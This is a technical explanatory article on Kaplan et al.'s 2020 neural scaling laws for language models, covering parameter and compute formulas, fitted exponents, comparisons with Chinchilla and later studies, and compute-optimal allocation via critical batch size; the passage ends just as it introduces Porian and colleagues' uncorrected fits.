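# The 2020 neural scaling laws of Kaplan et al. and the practice of scaling language models at a fixed width-to-depth ratio

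## Model size, training data, compute and the shape of a network

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) presented the best-known set, fitted to OpenAI's language models. It concluded that these three quantities strongly affect the error, while the network's proportions have little effect within reasonable limits. Most developers have since made their models wider and deeper together. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) plotted the width and depth of models from industry and earlier scaling studies, and most lay along a single line. It is therefore unclear how much the exponents in the fitted formulas depend on this shared relationship between width and depth.

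### Tokens and loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually common words or pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples. The complete list of tokens is called the vocabulary, and it includes single characters so that it can represent any word. A vocabulary of only characters would make the sequences very long, while one of only whole words would be enormous and would lack new words. Kaplan et al. used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

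Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average over many positions, measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. At 3 nats, the correct token typically gets a probability of about one in twenty. No model can reach zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. Losses are hard to compare across vocabularies, because splitting the text differently changes how much there is to predict in each token.

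### Width, depth and parameters

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table, the token embedding, to get a vector of numbers. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The length of these vectors is the network's width, d.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the depth, L. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, the network computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, compares it with "keys" from that position and the earlier ones, and takes a mixture of their "values", weighted by how well query and key match. The other part, a small network called an MLP, processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it again. Each part adds its result to the vector, so the width stays the same through every layer.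 After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into probabilities over the vocabulary.

Counting the weights takes one line for each part. Attention needs four matrices of size d × d (for queries, keys, values and the output), which makes 4d². The MLP normally expands to four times the width, so its two matrices hold 4d² weights each, or 8d² together. A layer therefore has about 12d² weights, and the whole stack has

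N ≈ 12 × L × d²

The number of parameters, N, is about twelve times the depth times the square of the width. Doubling the depth doubles N, and doubling the width quadruples it. Many newer models use a "gated" MLP with three matrices instead of two, but How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* notes that designers usually adjust the dimensions to keep the total about the same.

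This N excludes the embedding tables, as Kaplan and colleagues did because it gave them cleaner trends. The choice hardly matters for a large model but greatly changes the count for a small one. The smallest shape they mention in that comparison, 2 layers at width 128, has about 0.4 million weights in its layers and 6.6 million in its embeddings. Researchers fit scaling laws largely on small models, so how they count parameters can change the result.

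A network's aspect ratio is its width divided by its depth, d / L. Three of the networks that Kaplan and colleagues trained are nearly the same size but have very different aspect ratios. One of them has the shape of GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model of 2019.

| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 1,600 | 33 | 1.47 billion | 82 million |
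| 6 × 4,288 | 715 | 1.32 billion | 220 million |
| 207 × 768 | 3.7 | 1.47 billion | 39 million |

For the first row, N is 12 × 48 × 1,600² = 1,474,560,000. The six-layer network has an eighth as many layers but is nearly three times as wide, and because N grows with the square of the width, its N is within about 10 percent of that figure. Networks with similar N can still differ in practice. Each layer must wait for the one below it to finish, so 207 thin layers require many small steps in sequence, while chips can divide up the work inside each of six very wide layers.

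If the aspect ratio d / L is fixed at r, the formula becomes N ≈ 12d³ / r, and choosing the width also sets the depth and the parameter count. A model with ten times the parameters is then about 2.15 times as wide and 2.15 times as deep. Reaching that size by increasing only the width would take a model 3.2 times as wide, and increasing only the depth would take one 10 times as deep. A law fitted to models of one aspect ratio describes growth at that ratio, but the fit does not show whether the law holds when the ratio changes.

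### Compute

For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2N operations. Training also runs backward through the network to find out how the loss would change with each weight. As How To Scale Your Model derives it, every matrix then needs two further multiplications of the same size. One gives the gradient for the weights themselves, and the other gives the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. That adds 4N. Over D training tokens the total is

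C ≈ 6 × N × D

The usual unit for large amounts of compute is the PF-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the 48-layer network above on 23 billion tokens, roughly the size of Kaplan and colleagues' dataset, takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 2.4 PF-days.

The formula 6ND ignores the comparisons between queries and keys, which take more compute as the model reads longer text at once. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that these comparisons increase compute by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the width. At their context of 1,024 tokens, the increase is 2 percent for the network of width 4,288, 5 percent at width 1,600 and 11 percent at width 768. So 6ND understates the compute of a deep, narrow network more than that of a shallow, wide one. This does no harm within a family of one shape but complicates comparisons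 between shapes, so McLeish and colleagues wrote their own counting function. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, so the N that determines its compute is the number of parameters used per token, which can be far smaller than the total stored.

### Power laws and their exponents

A power law for the loss has the form L = k / N^α, where L now stands for the loss rather than the depth. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − α log N, which is a straight line with slope −α on a plot where both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^−α, whatever the starting value of N.

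Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 0.84, so a loss of 3.0 falls to about 2.5, and another tenfold increase lowers it to about 2.1. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Small differences in the exponent matter more over large increases in parameters. After a thousandfold increase, an exponent of 0.076 leaves 59 percent of the original loss, while an exponent of 0.095 leaves 52 percent.

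No such line can go on forever. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, described three stretches of the curve as data grows: a first one where the model does little better than guess, a middle one that follows a power law, and a last one where the error flattens out at a level no model can beat. One way to allow for that floor is to add a constant, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did at the AI laboratory DeepMind:

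L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor, the second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. When the fit includes E, only L − E follows straight lines, and the exponents are larger. An exponent of 0.35 from a fit with a floor and one of 0.076 from a fit without a floor can describe much the same data, so the two are not directly comparable.

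These are all loss exponents. An allocation exponent, a, describes how the best model size N grows with the compute budget C, as N ∝ C^a. Kaplan and colleagues found a to be 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5. Since C ≈ 6ND, the number of training tokens D grows as C^(1−a). With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means a model more than five times as large and not quite twice the tokens. With an exponent of 0.5, both grow by a factor of 3.2.

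The formula with a floor shows how one kind of exponent leads to the other. Fix C, so that a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest at the point where a slightly larger model gains exactly as much from the second term as it loses on the third, which happens when αA / N^α = βB / D^β. Substituting D = C / 6N and solving for N gives

a = β / (α + β)

The value of a depends only on the ratio of the two loss exponents, and is one half when they are equal. If loss falls faster with data than with parameters, β is the larger exponent and more of any new compute should go into parameters. Putting the loss exponents of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, into the same expression gives 0.56, well below their 0.73. They derived that figure from training curves, using a formula in training steps rather than tokens.

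### Tokens per parameter

A designer can also hold fixed the ratio D / N, the number of training tokens per parameter. This is equivalent to an allocation exponent of one half, because C then grows as N² and N grows as the square root of C. At an exponent of 0.73, the ratio shrinks by nearly a factor of three with every tenfold increase in compute.

The sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues list give 1.7 tokens per parameter for OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and 1.1 for DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio has become a rule of thumb, but it does not follow from equal exponents. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) implies that exponents of 0.35 give a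 ratio of 20 only if B is about 2.85 times A. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats 20 as a calibration on real training runs, and adds that developers often go far above it on purpose to get a small model that is cheap to run. The ratio of tokens to parameters does not constrain the aspect ratio, because a network of any shape can train on any number of tokens.

### What researchers believed before 2020

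Earlier evidence suggested that training data should grow faster than model size. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of increasing size, and searched for the best model at each step. In word-level language models, the loss fell with data at an exponent of about 0.066. The best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data, or 0.78 for a deeper variant. At 0.69, ten times the data called for about five times the parameters. Taken at face value and for a single pass over the data, this would mean that model size should grow as roughly the 0.4 power of compute, compared with the 0.73 power reported by Kaplan et al. in 2020. The comparison is loose because Hestness's group wanted the best model for a given dataset and set no limit on compute, and because their language models were recurrent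 networks, an older design.

Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, did look at compute. He trained small transformers without repeating data and recommended about 5 tokens per parameter, with the best model size growing in proportion to the length of training. This implies an allocation exponent of one half, about the same value that Chinchilla reported three years later. However, the recommendation was based on only three model sizes, and the acceptable range was 1.8 to 11.5 tokens per parameter.

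Rosenfeld et al. (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, modeled error as a function of both model size and data size. The core of their formula was a sum of a model term, a data term and a constant, the same form that Hoffmann's group later used. When fitted to image models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the data, the formula predicted the errors of the larger runs to within 4.5 percent on average. They also noted that training compute grows with the product of model and data size, and solved for the combination that reaches a given error with the least compute. So the method for dividing a compute budget existed by September 2019, though their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

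There was less evidence about shape. Hestness and colleagues found that going from two to four recurrent layers raised the loss by about 1.5 percent and did not change the exponent, which led them to think that architecture shifts the scaling line without changing its slope. Komatsuzaki varied only width. Rosenfeld and colleagues also scaled mainly by width, using a fixed rule for enlarging models. In a side experiment on a small image dataset they scaled depth, and their formula fitted about as well. This is only weak evidence that width and depth have similar effects, since one formula can fit both kinds of growth with different exponents.

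The most explicit advice came from image recognition, where *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) found that increasing only a network's width, depth or input resolution soon stopped helping, and that increasing all three together worked better. Compute in these networks rises in proportion to depth but with the square of width and of resolution. Tan and Le searched on a small network for the best growth factors, requiring each step to roughly double the compute, and found 1.2 for depth, 1.1 for width and 1.15 for resolution. They used the same factors for every larger model, though they acknowledged that searching on a large network might find better ones but would take too much compute. With these factors, width grows roughly as the square root of depth, and the ratio of width to depth falls by about 8 percent with each step. Kaplan et al. cited this result a few months later and put the corresponding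 power for language models at roughly one, so that width and depth grow at the same rate.

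## January 2020: the experiments of Kaplan et al. and the power laws they fitted

Kaplan and colleagues published their study on January 23, 2020. They trained many transformers on one collection of web text, varied the size of the model and the amount of text, and looked for simple formulas to predict the loss. They kept several training settings the same in nearly every run, and much of the later argument about their results concerns those settings.

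### The text and the models

The text came from WebText2, an enlarged version of the dataset behind GPT-2. OpenAI had built the original from pages that Reddit users linked to up to December 2017, keeping only links with at least 3 "karma" (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes) as a sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. WebText2 added links from January to October 2018. It contained 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, of which Kaplan and colleagues reserved 0.66 billion for testing. Their main measure was the average loss on this test text over a context of 1,024 tokens.

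The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Pearce and Song (2024) note in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the 2020 paper does not list its model configurations. But by the formula 12Ld², a single layer of width 8 has 768 weights, so the smallest models were toy networks. Many runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, which Hoffmann and colleagues later gave as one reason to distrust extrapolating the results to large models.

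### The settings they held fixed

Unless the paper states otherwise, every run used the same recipe:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of training | 250,000 steps |
| Batch size | 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 2¹⁹ = 524,288 tokens per step |
| Warmup | 3,000 steps, with the learning rate rising in a straight line |
| Decay | cosine curve down to zero |
| Learning rate | 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × log N |
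| Optimizer | Adam, or Adafactor above 1 billion parameters to save memory |
| Model size | non-embedding parameters |

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. The rule in the table gives larger models a lower rate because they diverged at rates that worked for small models. If the logarithm is natural, the rule gives a rate of about 0.0013 for a million parameters and 0.0003 for 1.5 billion. The rate reaches zero near 12 billion parameters, which is consistent with the warning in Kaplan et al. that the rule fails above 10 billion.

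A full run processed 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through WebText2. The warmup took 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, which is a small part of a full run but a large part of a short one. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) later identified this fixed warmup as one source of the high allocation exponent.

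Kaplan et al. tested the learning-rate schedule by training a model of 3 million parameters with many different schedules. The final loss differed little as long as the sum of the learning rates over the run was large enough and the schedule had a warmup and a final decay to nearly zero. The remaining differences were roughly 0.05 nats, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. This supports their choice of schedule for models trained to the end. It is much weaker support for using losses measured partway through a run, before the learning rate has decayed, which Hoffmann's group later objected to.

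### Leaving out the embeddings

When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against the total number of parameters, networks with one, two, three and six layers followed separate curves, so loss appeared to depend strongly on depth. When they left out the embedding parameters, the curves merged into one. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, clearly departed from it.

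For example, with the vocabulary and context length that Kaplan et al. used, a network of 2 layers at width 512 and one of 7 layers at width 384 both have about 32 million parameters in total. But the shallow network has 6.3 million in its layers, and the deep one has 12.4 million. If the loss depends mainly on the parameters in the layers, the deep network will reach a lower loss, and a plot against total parameters will make this look like a benefit of depth.

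Kaplan et al. concluded that the embedding matrix could probably be smaller without hurting performance. The single curve is a good reason to use the non-embedding count when predicting loss from size, but a weaker reason to leave the same weights out of the compute, since using the final matrix to produce the probabilities takes computation. Porian's group and Pearce and Song later found that leaving out these weights had raised the allocation exponent.

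### Three laws for three bottlenecks

Each of the three basic laws applies when one quantity limits the model and the others are plentiful.

| Bottleneck | Law | Loss remaining after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 84% |
| Data | L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 80% |
| Compute | L(C_min) = (3.1 × 10⁸ PF-days / C_min)^0.050 | 89% |

The large constant in each formula is the value at which the predicted loss would be exactly 1 nat; for parameters, it is 88 trillion. Kaplan et al. attach no deeper meaning to these constants, which depend on the vocabulary.

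For L(N), Kaplan et al. trained models to near convergence on all of WebText2. They left out of the fit one-layer networks and also the largest models, which had not fully converged. They report that including these models changes the result only slightly. A power law fitted the points much better than a logarithm.

The predicted loss of a model with N parameters is (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 nats. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this is 2.30 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the correct token. For a model with a million parameters, it is 4.0 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 55.

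For L(D), they trained one network of 36 layers and width 1,280, with about 708 million parameters, on subsets of the text. They stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. This law can only hold while the amount of data limits the loss more than the network's size does. At 22 billion tokens it predicts a loss of 2.1 nats, but L(N) predicts 2.4 nats for a network of this size even with unlimited text. The two predictions are equal at about 4.5 billion tokens, and beyond that point the network's size should be the main limit.

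The law for compute needed a correction because a fixed batch size is not equally efficient throughout training. Above a "critical" batch size, adding more text to each step saves few steps and wastes operations. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size depends on the loss a model has reached and not directly on the model's size. Their fit gives a critical size of about 0.27 million tokens at a loss of 4 nats and 1.1 million at a loss of 3.

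Their actual batches had 0.52 million tokens, so models at high loss were using batches that were too large. The quantity C_min is an estimate of the compute that would have been enough with much smaller batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

Here B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. At a loss of 4 nats, C_min is about a third of the compute spent, and at 3 nats it is about two thirds. Without this correction, the exponent for compute is 0.057 instead of 0.050. Kaplan et al. recommend the corrected law for predictions, which gives a loss of 2.7 nats for one PF-day and 2.4 for ten if the model has the best size for each budget.

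None of these laws includes a floor on the loss. Kaplan et al. saw no flattening at the upper end of their data, though they knew it had to come eventually. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a follow-up from October 2020, subtracted a fitted floor and applied the power laws to the rest.

### One law for parameters and data together

To describe models that are short of both parameters and data, Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws:

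L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

They based the form on three principles:

- **Rescaling.** A new vocabulary should multiply the loss by a constant factor. The formula allows this through changes in N_c and D_c.
- **Limits.** With unlimited data the formula should become L(N), and with an unlimited model it should become L(D). If D is infinite, the second term vanishes and the outer power cancels the α_D in the inner one, leaving (N_c / N)^α_N.
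- **A simple expansion for large datasets.** The penalty for having limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D once D is very large. Overfitting comes from chance features of the sample, and the variance of a sample falls as 1/D.

Kaplan et al. considered the last principle the most speculative. It is also why the formula treats parameters and data differently. They mention a symmetric alternative, in which each term has its own exponent and the sum has a further one, but this version has no such expansion and needs an additional parameter.

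Fitting all four constants at once gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. In the separate law for data, α_D is 0.095. Kaplan et al. call the joint fit excellent except on the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data takes only 40 steps.

In this law, D is the amount of distinct text, which a model may read several times before training stops. In the additive formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, D is the number of tokens processed, with no repetition. In their formula, a given amount of extra text also lowers the loss equally for models of every size, whereas in Kaplan's it lowers the loss more for larger models. Under Kaplan's formula, going from 5 to 10 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.02 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and by 0.09 nats for one with 1.5 billion.

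Recent evidence favors some interaction between model size and data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of training runs to estimate how the benefit of more data changes with model size. Under an additive law, the benefit would not change, but they found that it did, and that increasing model size and data together brought an extra reduction in loss.

Videau and colleagues' own formula raises the sum of the two terms to a free power and then adds a floor. Apart from the floor, this is the symmetric alternative that Kaplan and colleagues had passed over. On the Videau group's own grid of models, its average error for runs larger than any in the fit was 0.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the additive formula. On an older public grid, the gain for such runs was slight, from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. These tests support the interaction but not Kaplan's exact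 formula, which Videau and colleagues did not test.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reported a less favorable result for Kaplan's original formula. When fitted to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the formula explained on average 50 percent of the variation in loss at other ratios, compared with 78 percent for the additive formula. Part of the error arose because the fitting program sometimes left N_c and D_c at their starting values. Even so, the result shows that a formula can fit well at one ratio and predict poorly at others.

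### How much data avoids overfitting

The joint law also gives the penalty for having too little data. Dividing L(N, D) by the loss with unlimited data and subtracting 1 gives

δL = [ 1 + (N / N_c)^(α_N / α_D) × D_c / D ]^α_D − 1

Model size and data enter this expression only through the ratio N^0.74 / D, where 0.74 is 0.076 divided by 0.103. Kaplan and colleagues set the acceptable penalty at 0.02, their estimate of how much the loss varies between runs with different random seeds. Solving for D then gives, after rounding,

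D ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

For a model with 1 billion parameters, N^0.74 is about 4.6 million, so the rule requires about 23 billion tokens. This is almost exactly the size of WebText2, so Kaplan et al. expected very little overfitting on it for models below a billion parameters and mild overfitting for their largest models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the joint law gives a penalty of 2.7 percent, or about 0.06 nats, on the full dataset.

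Under this rule, a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much data. The requirement falls from roughly 138 tokens per parameter at a million parameters to 23 at a billion and 7 at a hundred billion. The figure at a billion is close to Chinchilla's 20 only by coincidence. Chinchilla's ratio is meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, whereas Kaplan's rule gives the amount of distinct text a model needs if it is trained until it stops improving. Kaplan et al. warned that training that long does not usually make the best use of compute.

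### Recurrent networks and other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that had dominated language modeling before transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers with the same data, context length and number of non-embedding parameters. But their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers' predictions kept improving through all 1,024. The transformers' lower average loss therefore came from their better use of distant text.

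In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, most of them on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, reached a lower loss than a transformer at every compute budget tested. When each model was the best size for its budget, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters had nearly the same loss. Beck and colleagues suggest that the xLSTM has an advantage because it needs less compute to combine information across tokens, which leaves more for a larger model. The gap between LSTMs and transformers that Kaplan's team found in 2020 was thus a limitation of the LSTMs of that time, not of recurrent networks in general.

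The 2020 study also measured loss on text unlike the training data, using Wikipedia, two collections of books, and Common Crawl, a broad sample of the web. Loss on each fell with model size at nearly the same exponent as loss on WebText2, and differed from it by a roughly constant amount. A model's loss on these other texts depended on its loss on WebText2, not on how long it had trained. Among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, depth did not affect how well performance carried over to the other texts.

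All of those models were trained on WebText2, so the experiment could not show how a different training set would change the result. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined this with over 6,000 checkpoints saved during the training of transformers and models with a different architecture, Mamba. The relationship between losses on two kinds of text again followed a power law, with a floor for each loss. Changing the training data moved this curve substantially, while changing the architecture moved it only slightly and changing model size, including width and depth, hardly moved it at all. This extends the 2020 result to many more models, but it also means that the size of the gap depends on the training data.

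### The authors' own caveats

An appendix to the 2020 paper lists reasons for caution. The most basic is that Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theoretical explanation for any of their laws, so they could not say when the laws would stop holding. They found the laws for model size and compute "especially mysterious".

There is now a theory for the effect of data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. It starts from the fact that tokens far apart in a text are only weakly related, so a model needs a lot of data to distinguish the relationship from chance. If the strength of the relationship falls with distance n as n^−β, and the noise in a sample of P tokens falls as 1/√P, then the greatest useful distance grows as P^(1/2β). Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict,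 and the remaining uncertainty falls toward its floor as n^−γ. Together these give a loss above the floor that falls as

P^(−γ / 2β)

Both β and γ can be estimated without fitting the loss-against-data curve. The predicted exponents closely matched the curves for transformers trained on short children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory assumes that the model is large enough and quickly learns to use whatever context the data makes useful. Its exponent describes how loss falls towards a floor, whereas Kaplan's 0.095 comes from a fit with no floor. The theory does not cover how loss scales with parameters or compute.

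Kaplan and colleagues also warned that they had not studied small datasets thoroughly. They used 10 percent dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting, and did not adjust it for model or dataset size. Weight decay, another way to limit overfitting, shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. In the experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 1.4 billion parameters needed twice as much weight decay as one with 300 million, and without this tuning the larger model could wrongly appear to be worse. Some of the overfitting that Kaplan's team measured in large models may therefore have come from too little regularization, in which case their rule would overstate how much data such models need.

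They also had little confidence in their formula for the critical batch size far outside the losses they had measured. They had tuned the learning rate, but they acknowledged that they might have missed another setting with an important effect on scaling, such as the scale of the initial weights or the optimizer's momentum. They noted that the best learning rate depends on how far training will go. A short run might tolerate a higher rate than one that continues to convergence, but they had not tested this.

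## January 2020: how a compute budget was to be divided between parameters and tokens

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. The separate laws for parameters and data do not show which is better, because a run on a limited budget usually ends well before the loss stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues therefore worked from learning curves, which record the loss throughout training. They corrected the curves for the fixed batch size, fitted one formula to models of all sizes, and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each amount of compute.

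### The critical batch size

At every step, the training program uses one batch of text to estimate the gradient, which tells it how to change the weights. A batch is only a sample, so the estimate is noisy, and the variance of the noise falls in proportion to 1/B, where B is the batch size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated how much a step can lower the loss despite this noise:

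progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B)

The gradient noise scale, B_noise, is in its simplest form the total variance of the gradients from single examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the batch size B is far below B_noise, doubling it nearly halves the number of steps in the run and uses about the same amount of data. Once B is far above B_noise, doubling it barely reduces the number of steps, so about half the compute is wasted.

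The derivation treats the loss as a quadratic function near the current weights and assumes an ideal step size. McCandlish and colleagues admit to "many unfounded assumptions", but they tested the result on eight tasks, from image classification to the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude.

For a whole run, the theory relates the number of steps S and the number of examples E (here, tokens) needed to reach a given loss:

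(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps in which a run could reach a given loss, using very large batches, and E_min is the fewest tokens, using very small ones. No batch size achieves both. A run at the critical batch size, B_crit = E_min / S_min, takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues measured B_crit by training transformers of two sizes at many batch sizes and fitting this relation at many values of the loss. They found

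B_crit = 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/0.21) tokens

where L is the loss. The critical size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13 percent.

Two models are limited evidence that the critical batch size does not depend directly on model size, but later work also finds that model size matters little. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly during training and found a similar trend in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed at each batch size hardly changes with model size but does change with the number of training tokens. Researchers now often predict the critical batch size from the number of training tokens, D, rather than from the loss. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law from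 Zhang et al. (2024) in which the critical batch size grows as D^0.47.

According to critical batch size theory, all batches well below the critical size use compute equally well. Porian and colleagues instead found that each model had a best batch size, with higher loss for both smaller and larger batches. They suspect that more tuning of the optimizer might remove the penalty for small batches.

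### Correcting the steps and the compute

Because E = B × S, the relation between steps and tokens leads to the formula for C_min, the compute that would have been enough with tiny batches. It also gives the number of steps that would have been enough with enormous ones:

S_min = S / (1 + B_crit / B)

With batches of about half a million tokens, S_min is about two thirds of the actual number of steps at a loss of 4 nats and about one third at 3 nats. For compute, these fractions are reversed.

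Kaplan and colleagues say they did not train at the critical batch size because it keeps changing as the loss falls. Their corrected figures are therefore estimates for runs that they mostly did not carry out.

### A formula for learning curves

They fitted the corrected curves with a sum of two terms:

L(N, S_min) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S_min)^0.76

The size term is the loss the model would reach if it trained indefinitely on unlimited text. The training term is the extra loss from stopping early. Its constants are the same for every model size, so in this formula, stopping at the same S_min adds the same number of nats to the loss of a large model as to that of a small one.

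The exponent for steps is ten times the exponent for parameters. Training for ten times as many steps removes 83 percent of the training term, while using ten times as many parameters removes only 16 percent of the size term. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size term is 2.27 nats, and the training term falls from 0.52 nats at 5,000 steps to 0.09 at 50,000. After that, only a larger model can lower the loss much.

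Kaplan's team fitted the formula to every step after the warmup, including those where the learning rate was still high. They called the fits imperfect but compelling, and noted that the formula works best late in training and fails very early on.

### Finding the best model size

The minimum compute for a run is C_min = 6 × N × B_crit × S_min. If C_min is fixed, a model with 1 percent more parameters must train for about 1 percent fewer steps. The larger size lowers the size term by 0.077 percent, and the lost steps raise the training term by 0.76 percent. At the best size, the gain and the loss are equal:

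0.077 × size term = 0.76 × training term

The batch size also depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so the batch size does not affect this condition.

The training term is therefore about a tenth of the size term. Whatever the compute budget, training should stop when the loss is about 10 percent above the model's converged value. If a model would converge to 2.5 nats, the best use of compute is to stop training at about 2.75. Continuing would still lower the loss, but a larger model could reach the same loss with less compute.

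Kaplan and colleagues compared compute-efficient training with the usual practice of the time, which they assumed was to stop at a loss about 2 percent above the converged value. To reach the same loss, the compute-efficient run uses a model 2.7 times as large, about an eighth as many steps and 65 percent less compute.

The growth rates follow from the same condition. Both terms must stay in proportion to the total loss, so reaching a lower loss L requires N to grow as L^(−1/α_N), the number of steps as L^(−1/α_S) and the batch size as L^(−1/α_B). Here α_N, α_S and α_B are the exponents for parameters, steps and batch size. Compute is proportional to the product of all three quantities, so the loss falls as a power of compute with the exponent

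α_C = 1 / (1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S)

and the best model size grows as C_min to the power α_C / α_N. For example, lowering the loss by 10 percent takes 4 times the parameters, 1.65 times the batch size and 1.15 times the steps, or 7.6 times the compute. Most of the compute goes into parameters because α_N is by far the smallest of the three exponents.

### The advice

The published advice uses an exponent of 0.73, which comes from fitting the best model sizes in the corrected learning curves. The formula served as a check on that value.

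| Quantity | Grows as | Value at 1 PF-day | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | C_min^0.73 | 1.3 billion | 5.4 times |
| Batch size | C_min^0.24 | 2 million tokens | 1.7 times |
| Minimum steps | C_min^0.03 | 5,400 | 1.07 times |
| Tokens | C_min^0.27 | 20 billion | 1.9 times |

A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps, so the number of tokens is about twice the batch size times that minimum. Under the split Kaplan et al. recommend, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from about 15 at 1 PF-day to 0.6 at 1,000 PF-days.

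Almost all the growth in tokens goes into larger batches. A developer with enough chips can process these in parallel, so training a much larger model would take hardly any more sequential steps. Kaplan and colleagues thought the number of steps might not need to grow at all. Their exponent of 0.03 for steps comes from subtracting 0.73 and 0.24 from 1, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If the critical batch size grows as D^0.47 instead, tokens growing as C^0.27 would mean batches growing as C^0.13 and steps as C^0.14.

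Near the best size, the compute needed to reach a given loss changes little with model size. By Kaplan et al.'s formula, models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Developers can therefore choose a smaller model that takes less compute to run, or a larger one that needs fewer training steps. But the best size is also hard to measure, because a 20 percent difference in compute changes the loss by about 1 percent, or 0.03 nats at a loss of 3, which is no more than the difference between repeated runs. The allocation exponent therefore has to be estimated from a trend across many models, since a single comparison can hardly distinguish the best size from twice that size.

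### From 0.88 to 0.73

Without the correction for batch size, the best model size in the same runs grew much faster, as C^0.88. Porian and colleagues give both fits, with C in PF-days:

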